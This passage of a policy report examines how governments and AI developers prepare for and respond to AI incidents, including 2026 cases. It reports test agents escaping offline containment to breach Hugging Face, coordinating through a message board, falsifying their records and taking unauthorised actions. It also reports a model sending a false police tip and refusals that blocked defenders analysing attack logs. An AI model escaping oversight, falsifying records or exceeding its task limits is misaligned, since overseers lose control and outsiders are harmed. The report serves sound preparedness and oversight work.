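| Who was able to act | Hugging Face on its servers; OpenAI on its agents and tests | Anthropic on its tests; the police on the tip |
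| Who contained it | Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt its machines; OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away | Nothing was left to contain |

OpenAI had the earliest chance to prevent the attack. Its managers opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, but they did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Staff repaired the service and cleared the message board without realising its importance, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

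Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company responded well to the attack on it. Its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real warnings, caught the intrusion. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face was already containing the damage. But METR could not explain why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, so the company's response may not be the only reason the attack died down.

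For at least four days, law enforcement had a report of an attack by AI agents, but nobody knew which company could stop them. The delay gave the agents more time to act. They had turned back to OpenAI's internal network on 13 July, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster there. If an official had been able to ask every large developer on 16 July to check the tests it was running, the delay might have been considerably shorter.

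The false tip did less harm but took much longer to find. According to Fortune, it was in the Philadelphia police's spam folder the whole time. If an officer had read it, detectives might have spent time on an innocent person. The police later criticised the delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip, not between detection and the call to the police. They would therefore have learned of it only slightly sooner under a law requiring companies to report within one or three days of discovery. Detecting the tip sooner would have required someone to check what the model was sending.

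### What governments found for themselves

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists who informed the public about the year's incidents: independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. Government evaluators are the main exception to the pattern in the table. UK government testers reported an incident with a Claude model, separate from the four incidents that Anthropic announced. They could do this because they were testing a frontier model themselves.

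Agencies without such access did worse, even when a model contacted them directly. The State Department received 20 applications from a model, and the Philadelphia police received a tip from one. Anthropic came forward to explain in both cases. This is understandable, because a form filled in by a model can look much like one filled in by a careless person. To tell them apart, an agency would need developers to mark their agents' traffic. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.

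Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If so, officials know about only a small and probably unrepresentative sample, the cases that a victim caught or a developer looked for and chose to publish.

OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but the state sued OpenAI over it in November.

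### Ten practices for companies

On 16 October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on incidents of this kind. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The examples in the table also draw on Johnson's and Hoefer's descriptions.

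| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access a task requires; run drills; let outsiders report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checks on the monitors themselves | Do not rely only on other AI systems to watch the agents |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Keep logs that are hard to tamper with; decide in advance when to end a test |
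| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before work resumes | Find the root cause; brief senior leaders on the risks before they restart a project |
| Report | 8. Contact with affected parties; 9. Notice to government; 10. Public information | Share near misses with the three agencies as well as incidents |

The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and those actions compromise human oversight or the limits the operator set on the task. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data. A control incident also need not involve hacking, so an agent that made unauthorised payments would qualify.

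The most useful part of the definition is that it includes events that affect nobody outside the company. By that standard, OpenAI arguably had a control incident in late May, when agents that were supposed to be offline reached the internet, six weeks before any of them reached Hugging Face. If OpenAI had classified it as one and told the government, officials would have had time to warn other developers running similar tests. But the NSA's own announcement describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026), which a company could read as excluding anything that stays within its test network.

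The definition also leaves out a large class of emergencies. If a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they do not consider the case primarily a control incident. The criminal attack on hospitals in the planning examples would fall under ordinary cybersecurity rules.

Companies still make most of the decisions. They judge whether an action was "significant", set their own severity scale (the agencies list a common one as future work) and choose the outside auditors. Critics quoted by Johnson say OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. Developers would also have to change their habits to follow the advice on monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that they rely almost entirely on AI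 systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though the agencies say they may also suit deployers. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, aims its incident response guide more directly at organisations that run AI systems, including their senior managers and security teams. A hospital or tax office would find the guide more relevant than advice on training runs.

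### What a state would need

The American guidance tells companies how to prepare, but a government also needs a plan for its own response once a company has called. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign actor, and a public model that helps users make biological weapons after its safeguards fail. By July 2026, something like the first emergency had happened in a mild form.

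*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), uses "loss of control" only for cases in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. In the Hugging Face attack, oversight failed, but there was no catastrophe. The attack is therefore a fair test of detection but a weak test of whether anyone could contain a model that was spreading and resisting removal.

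*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more specific plan. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", an argument that the system is safe enough in certain respects. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and could demand information to find the cause. The table compares these elements with what the United States had in the autumn of 2026.

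| Element | Proposal of 2025 | United States, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's security case | A shared definition of control incidents, in voluntary guidance |
| Notice | Within 24 hours of discovery | A White House demand for immediate disclosure; an official assigned to design the process |
| Containment | A government agency coordinates it | In the Hugging Face case, the two companies did it |
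| Investigation | Legal access to the developer's information | In the Hugging Face case, METR investigated by invitation |

The US government has therefore made some progress since 2024 on definitions and reporting channels, but less on containment and investigation. The proposal would have missed much of the Hugging Face attack because it requires a security case only before public release, and the main model was never meant for release. Extending mandatory reporting to training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends, would close that gap.

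Developers' plans don't cover a full emergency response either. Their frontier safety frameworks are policies that set out dangerous capability levels and matching safeguards. Zhang and Kodama (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, compare these frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency system and find that the core of the frameworks corresponds to prevention and monitoring. The phases after something has gone wrong would need other plans, many of which the state would have to write.

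In the United States, the obvious starting point is the plan for ordinary cyberattacks. A draft from CISA (2024) divides the work into four parts: helping to secure the systems under attack, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and managing the effects on the victim's operations. This suits Hugging Face's side of the July attack quite well but OpenAI's side badly, because OpenAI did not know its software was attacking anyone. Officials would have needed the company's help within hours, and pursuing it like a criminal gang might have made its staff slower to talk.

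American officials know that the roles are unclear. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, two days after the first OpenAI agent left a note for others, and more than 400 people took part. Slides from the event, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to an authority and from incident response. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists remaining work: updating the agency's general guidelines on cyber incidents, improving the collection of evidence, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users each have to do.

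Older parts of the system were also incomplete. A rule to make cyber incident reporting mandatory was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no place on the new task force. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had named incident response as one of three capacities the federal government needed to strengthen, along with awareness of new risks and faster policy-making. This is hard partly because technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, according to the think tank's full report.

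When Hugging Face was attacked, its analysts first asked leading commercial models to help them read the attackers' logs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender who pastes in attack commands from an attacker. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on their own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A government response team could face the same refusals in the first hour of an emergency, and planners could easily miss this risk. The team can avoid the problem with little effort by testing a suitable model in advance or by arranging special access with a developer, such as the access OpenAI gave Hugging Face afterwards.

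### Rehearsing an emergency

Exercises can expose such problems before an attack does. The new US guidance recommends that companies hold them, and the 24-country assessment gives governments credit for doing so.

In slides for NIST, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, describes an inexpensive 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system used in a high-stakes setting. Such an exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to take charge, but it can't show whether a cloud company answers its emergency number on a Sunday or whether the official on duty has the legal power to ask for anything.

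A fuller exercise could follow the July timeline. Suppose that on a Saturday, a national software company messages Marenia's officials to report that AI agents are in its systems and nobody knows whose they are. The organisers have secretly asked a foreign developer to play the source, and its staff will admit this only if asked the right question. The data regulator finds the message on Monday. The cyber agency has no list of developers to call. Its analysts paste the logs into a commercial model, which declines to help.

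The organisers would measure how long Marenia took to notice the message, reach the right developer and find someone with authority to act. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether anything had improved. Other countries could compare these times with their own.

### Small damage, late discovery

The system arguably worked. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The companies published embarrassing details, and OpenAI let outsiders examine more than a thousand transcripts. The US government issued guidance less than three months after OpenAI's first disclosure, which is quick for three agencies working together. Victims and private security firms discover many ordinary cyberattacks before any government does, so it is unreasonable to expect a government to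 monitor every server.

The small damage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was small largely due to the agents' goal, which was to pass a test. Agents with the same skills and a more harmful goal could have used the control these agents gained over Hugging Face's servers to destroy data or plant malicious software, and would have had days to do it. The next model may also be better at hiding, since some of these agents had already learned to falsify their records.

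For the victim, an attack by AI agents is comparable to an ordinary cyberattack. The difference is that the agents' developer may be the only organisation able to identify them and switch them off. It may also have commercial reasons to delay reporting the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic did come forward, but a smaller or more secretive company might not. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure therefore can't tell whether a lack of reports means a lack of incidents.

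The evidence on legal power is less clear. The US government showed in June that it could make Anthropic withdraw a released model, so it has some power to act once it knows which company is involved. Nobody has tested whether it could make a company shut down an unreleased internal model overnight, and most countries have no frontier developer on their territory to give orders to. On 2 December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology urged Congress to strengthen the country's institutions, in testimony published as *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

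On this record, governments could probably help manage an AI emergency that a company had already found and explained to them. They could not count on finding one themselves. In July, even the developer took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise the agents as its own. The cheapest improvement would be to appoint a duty officer with a tested list of contacts at every large developer. The British testers' result also supports giving more governments direct access to frontier models, because in that case officials found a problem before a company told them about it.

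## Are developers better prepared than governments?

As their leading role in the incidents of 2026 suggests, developers are better prepared than governments for one part of the job, which is controlling their own models. The leading developers have written policies for testing their models and holding back dangerous ones, and OpenAI can now stop its research models within seconds of an order. But these policies deal mainly with preventing harm and contain little about what happens once a model has harmed people outside the company. By mid-2026, four of the largest developers had also weakened the promises that would be hardest for them to keep.

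### How a frontier safety framework works

A developer uses its frontier safety framework to decide when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and models that act on their own. They rely on if-then commitments, and some of the conditions have already nearly been met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

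OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole process in 2026:

1. **Threshold.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In hacking, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
2. **Tests.** In August OpenAI suspected that Astra might reach that level. After more evaluations it concluded on 1 September that Astra did, as it announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. No OpenAI model had received the designation before.
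3. **Safeguards.** OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model the promise also covers development, whether or not the company plans a release.
4. **Decision.** A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

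The phrase "sufficiently minimized" is the framework's weak point. The framework specifies who judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but gives no measurement that an outsider could repeat to check that judgement.

### What the three largest developers promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July.

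Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It names four thresholds:

- models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new ones;
- models with enough access and independence that they could sabotage important work, for instance the training of their successors;
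- models that automate research, above all research on AI.

For each threshold, Anthropic describes the safety argument that every frontier developer should be able to make, but it says it cannot commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such lines are to draw. The company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. In July Anthropic added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Suppose that human researchers achieve half as much as before because the easy discoveries are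 gone, and AI tools make up the difference. The speed test would not be met, although the company would depend heavily on AI to do its research. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The definition matters because several of the company's strongest promises apply only to models beyond this threshold, which it calls "highly capable".

Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including the most worrying ones it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out a chain of claims, some of them modest, such as that catastrophic harm from a hidden, pervasive flaw in a model's goals is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable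 model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, can also request a review.

A second publication, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals against which Anthropic publicly grades itself. In February, the company set a goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Because Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself, the roadmap is better evidence of effort than of safety.

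Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" for the same purpose. The company has extended the framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used internally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised the additions but could not tell which body at the company could halt a release over its executives' objections.

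| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Misuse, including manipulation; misaligned models |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear to the Future of Life Institute |
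| Outside review | Compulsory in one narrow case, or when the Trust asks | Outside testing of the most capable models before release | No genuinely independent audit, in the Institute's view |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Delay promised only if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are careful | Safeguards may fall if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Pledge to pause weakened |

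### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic gives a serious reason for dropping its promise to pause. The danger to society depends on every developer, and if the careful ones stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The careful ones would also lose the advanced models they need for safety research. Anthropic has therefore replaced the general promise with three conditional ones:

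- if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead;
- if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary;
- if one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but may not delay.

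The most likely situation falls outside all of these. If three companies were within months of each other and one were careless, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its rivals would be safe, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then. If it justified going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that others already create, the board and the Trust would both have to approve. Their approval is a real check, but both bodies are part of the company's own structure.

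OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger, as long as it announces the change, judges that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defends the change and points out that the company could always revise its policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic mentioned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. On this account, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to, because its old promise was never as firm as many readers thought. He describes the text fairly, but his point weakens the case for relying on any framework that its author can rewrite. Anthropic's board can approve a new version in consultation with the Trust, and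 the company doesn't have to publish it before the day it takes effect.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the harsher view that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The events of September complicate both positions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days without waiting for its rivals to do the same, so a developer can evidently pause briefly on its own. No developer has yet tried the long pause that the old promises implied, which might have lasted until researchers solved a hard problem.

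Developers continue to revise their policies. Anthropic plans a framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, the company announced that it had activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

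### How outsiders grade the developers

The best-known assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. Staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

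Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 on a four-point scale), while OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company got above a C− on existential safety, meaning its plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

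Small differences between companies mean little. If one of the seven experts had marked OpenAI two grades lower throughout, its average would have fallen by 2/7, or 0.29, which is more than its lead over Google DeepMind. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. Several of the experts argue publicly for much stricter controls on AI, but their main findings rest on public documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and their frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

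*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses affordance analysis to sort the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request or merely encourage a practice. The framework requests tests for three dangers but does not demand any. It gives low priority to 21 of the 24 risk categories in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue. Even within a category it covers only part of the danger, since it does not request tests of whether a model could help build autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

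The figure of 21 out of 24 is less damaging than it sounds, because OpenAI wrote the framework for the most severe harms, and trying to cover every category in a general catalogue would probably make it cover the worst ones less well. The lack of firm requirements matters more, because OpenAI could skip a test without breaking its own policy. It did test Astra in 2026, and labelled it Critical at some commercial cost. So far the company has done more than the framework requires, but this is reassuring only as long as the same people want to continue.

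Comparing developers with one another is even harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies set their thresholds for hacking, biology and automated AI research ad hoc, with little justification. Many are impossible to compare or audit. For example, Anthropic's first threshold for biological weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training. Meta's critical level, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. A model that cut the work of making a pathogen from three years to one might meet Anthropic's threshold but not Meta's, since a determined group could have managed without it. Both companies could then say they had kept their commitments, although only Anthropic had added protections.

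If one developer reports to a government that its model is "Critical" and another reports nothing, officials cannot tell whether the second developer's model is safer or its threshold is higher.

### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI revised its safety arrangements more than any other developer in 2026, mostly because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its next model's training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was also rewriting its safety rules. The same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team. A company can keep a framework in force after moving its specialists to other teams, but outsiders then find it harder to tell who has the time and authority to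 apply it.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting such problems. Another incident followed on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network that translates internet names into addresses. According to OpenAI's timeline, published in the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

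During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The new arrangements have three main parts. The first is containment by stage, which OpenAI described on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models in training have no internet connection, because the company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage. It also uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways out. Once employees start to use a model for their work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and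 tests the model's alignment beforehand. After release, the company also investigates suspicious customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The second part is a halt system called Control Room. It stops the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include a way to stop it. OpenAI is working to remove the remaining delay. In September, however, staff took two and a half hours to investigate and end the job, and most of that time passed before the order. Control Room shortens only the time after the order. The September response was still much faster than the one in July, when OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents.

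The third part is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because engineers cannot predict how AI will behave at each new level of ability as well as they can predict how an aircraft will behave.

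Critics can point out that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still has no veto. Before the July attack, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the group, but the November arrangements only let it review decisions at each stage. OpenAI also still writes and judges its own safety arguments. It has begun to admit outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will examine the company's models and monitoring on its premises. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but the assessors enter by invitation, as METR's researchers did in the summer.

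The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's judgement of Anthropic applies to both companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he writes that its safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate, and that a developer can be the best available and still be insufficient.

### When prevention fails

Every measure described so far is meant to keep a model from doing harm or to stop it inside the company. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that such measures address only half the problem, because even very reliable prevention eventually fails. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and faces 100 independent challenges, the chance that it fails at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Mengesha concludes that additional effort may achieve more if it goes into preparing a response, but not that developers should do less prevention.

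Existing frameworks have triggers for single dangers inside a single company. Mengesha gives examples that none of these triggers cover: a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, criminals who run large numbers of agents, and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. In such a case, the people who have to act together would first discuss it during the crisis.

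Developers have little reason to fix this themselves. Suppose a joint response team would cost €10 million, save each of five developers €4 million in damage and save the public €100 million. No developer would pay for it alone, since it would spend €10 million to save €4 million. If all five shared the cost, each would spend €2 million to save €4 million, but each would do better if the other four paid. Mengesha adds that companies gain from being vague, because a developer that publishes exactly what it would do in a crisis has less room to bargain with regulators and competitors later.

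Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When nobody knew how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Frontier AI developers face the same kind of uncertainty. They disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies and cannot tell what the others would do on reaching it.

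Other dangerous fields have settled some of these matters in advance. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. In the United States, each critical industry has a lead agency that brings its companies together. These systems took decades to develop, often after disasters, and there may not be time to learn as slowly with AI.

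Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans. If a developer was relying on a cloud company to cut off an escaped model, but the cloud company planned to wait for a court order, officials would discover the conflict before a crisis.

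In July, the search for the source of the Hugging Face attack might have been shorter if every large developer had promised to check its running tests within six hours of any report of unknown AI agents.

A company could file a plan with the registry and never intend to carry it out, so Mengesha suggests that it deposit money and lose it if it fails to act. Good plans could also earn lighter regulation or access to public computing. The collected plans would help an attacker, so Mengesha would restrict who could read them. Like a national AI strategy, a filed plan would show only an intention until somebody tested it in a drill.

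### Developers and governments compared

The two sides have almost opposite strengths.

| | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Information about models | Test results and logs for their own models, including unreleased ones; little about rivals' | What developers report, and their own tests where they have access |
| Expert staff | Most of the specialists; Anthropic alone shows its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees | Small teams, competing with much higher private salaries |
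| Money | Large sums that managers can redirect quickly, or cut | Tax revenue, but slow budgets and many other claims on it |
| Speed | Seconds to stop a research model at OpenAI, once someone gives the order | Days to months, unless a law already provides for urgent action |
| Legal powers | Contracts with customers and suppliers | Orders, inspections, fines and criminal law |
| Reach over other actors | None over rivals or over models copied elsewhere | Everyone on their territory, but few people abroad |
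| Duty to the public | Limited; most safety promises are voluntary, though some laws now apply | General, with voters and courts to enforce it |

The row on money is the hardest to fill in with comparable numbers. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, then one of the largest public commitments of this kind. Anthropic offered a similar amount, up to $100 million in usage credits, for a single programme, Project Glasswing, though credits for its own product cost the company less than their face value. Neither figure shows how much either side spends on emergencies. Anthropic's policy makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring "sufficient resources" but sets no minimum budget or staffing level, so the company could cut both without changing the policy.

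The main difference between developers and governments is that they prepare for different events, and more money would not change that. Developers prepare for one of their own models turning out to be dangerous, while governments prepare for harm on their territory, whatever its cause. Most government plans for hospitals, power and policing would work the same way in an emergency unrelated to AI. Both approaches are sensible for the organisations concerned, but leading developers acknowledge that their part is not enough. Anthropic writes that outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into practice. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release.

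An escaped model would expose gaps between what developers and governments are prepared to handle. Suppose a frontier model copies itself from its developer's systems to rented servers in Marenia and two other countries, and uses those servers to break into banks. The developer's halt system stops the original within a minute but has no effect on the copies, because they run on other companies' machines.

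Somebody then has to establish whose model it is, and each developer can search only its own records. Once a developer recognises the model as its own, its engineers can best predict how the copies will behave, but they have no right to enter the cloud companies' systems. Marenia's government could give them that right if it had a suitable law. It would also need to ask the other two governments to act at the same time, since copies that survive in one country can spread again to the others.

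Someone must also decide whether this is an emergency. The developer has its own danger levels, the banks follow the rules for cyberattacks, and Marenia's emergency agency has no threshold for AI, so each could reasonably wait for another to act first. Later, the banks will need help restoring their systems and customers will want their money back. Neither the developer's safety framework nor Marenia's flood plan provides for this.

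The missing parts are therefore a way to trace a model across companies, the power to stop copies that its developer no longer controls, a common threshold for declaring an emergency, and an agreed source of help for victims. Developers could supply most of the knowledge for all four, and governments most of the authority. Hiring more testers at Anthropic or more emergency planners in Marenia would improve each side's own work, but these gaps would remain until someone was responsible for combining the two sides' work.

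## Should developers or the state lead?

Preparing for transformative AI requires both developers' knowledge and governments' authority, and people disagree about how much of the work the state should take on. Some want developers to lead through voluntary commitments. Others want the state to set safety requirements and check that the companies building the models meet them. A smaller group wants the state to direct or run frontier development.

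| | Developers lead | The state sets requirements | The state runs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the models | Companies | Companies | One project under state control |
| Who decides what is safe enough | Company leaders and boards | A public authority, under a law | The officials in charge of the project |
| Who checks | Auditors the company hires | State testers or approved auditors | Other parts of government |
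| Closest example | The White House accord of 2026 | Aviation safety | The Manhattan Project |

### The White House accord

People who want developers to lead argue that a company knows its own models better than any official does and can change a safeguard much faster than Congress can change a law. A company also has a commercial reason to be careful, since customers may leave if they don't trust it. President Trump adds that restrictions would stifle a technology in which the United States leads China.

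On 29 September 2026 this view became US policy in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, the title uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Six executives signed it with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies:

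1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release, and that keep models from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

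The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. None of these commitments is legally binding. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open making the four steps law later. Participants disagree about how much the accord settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

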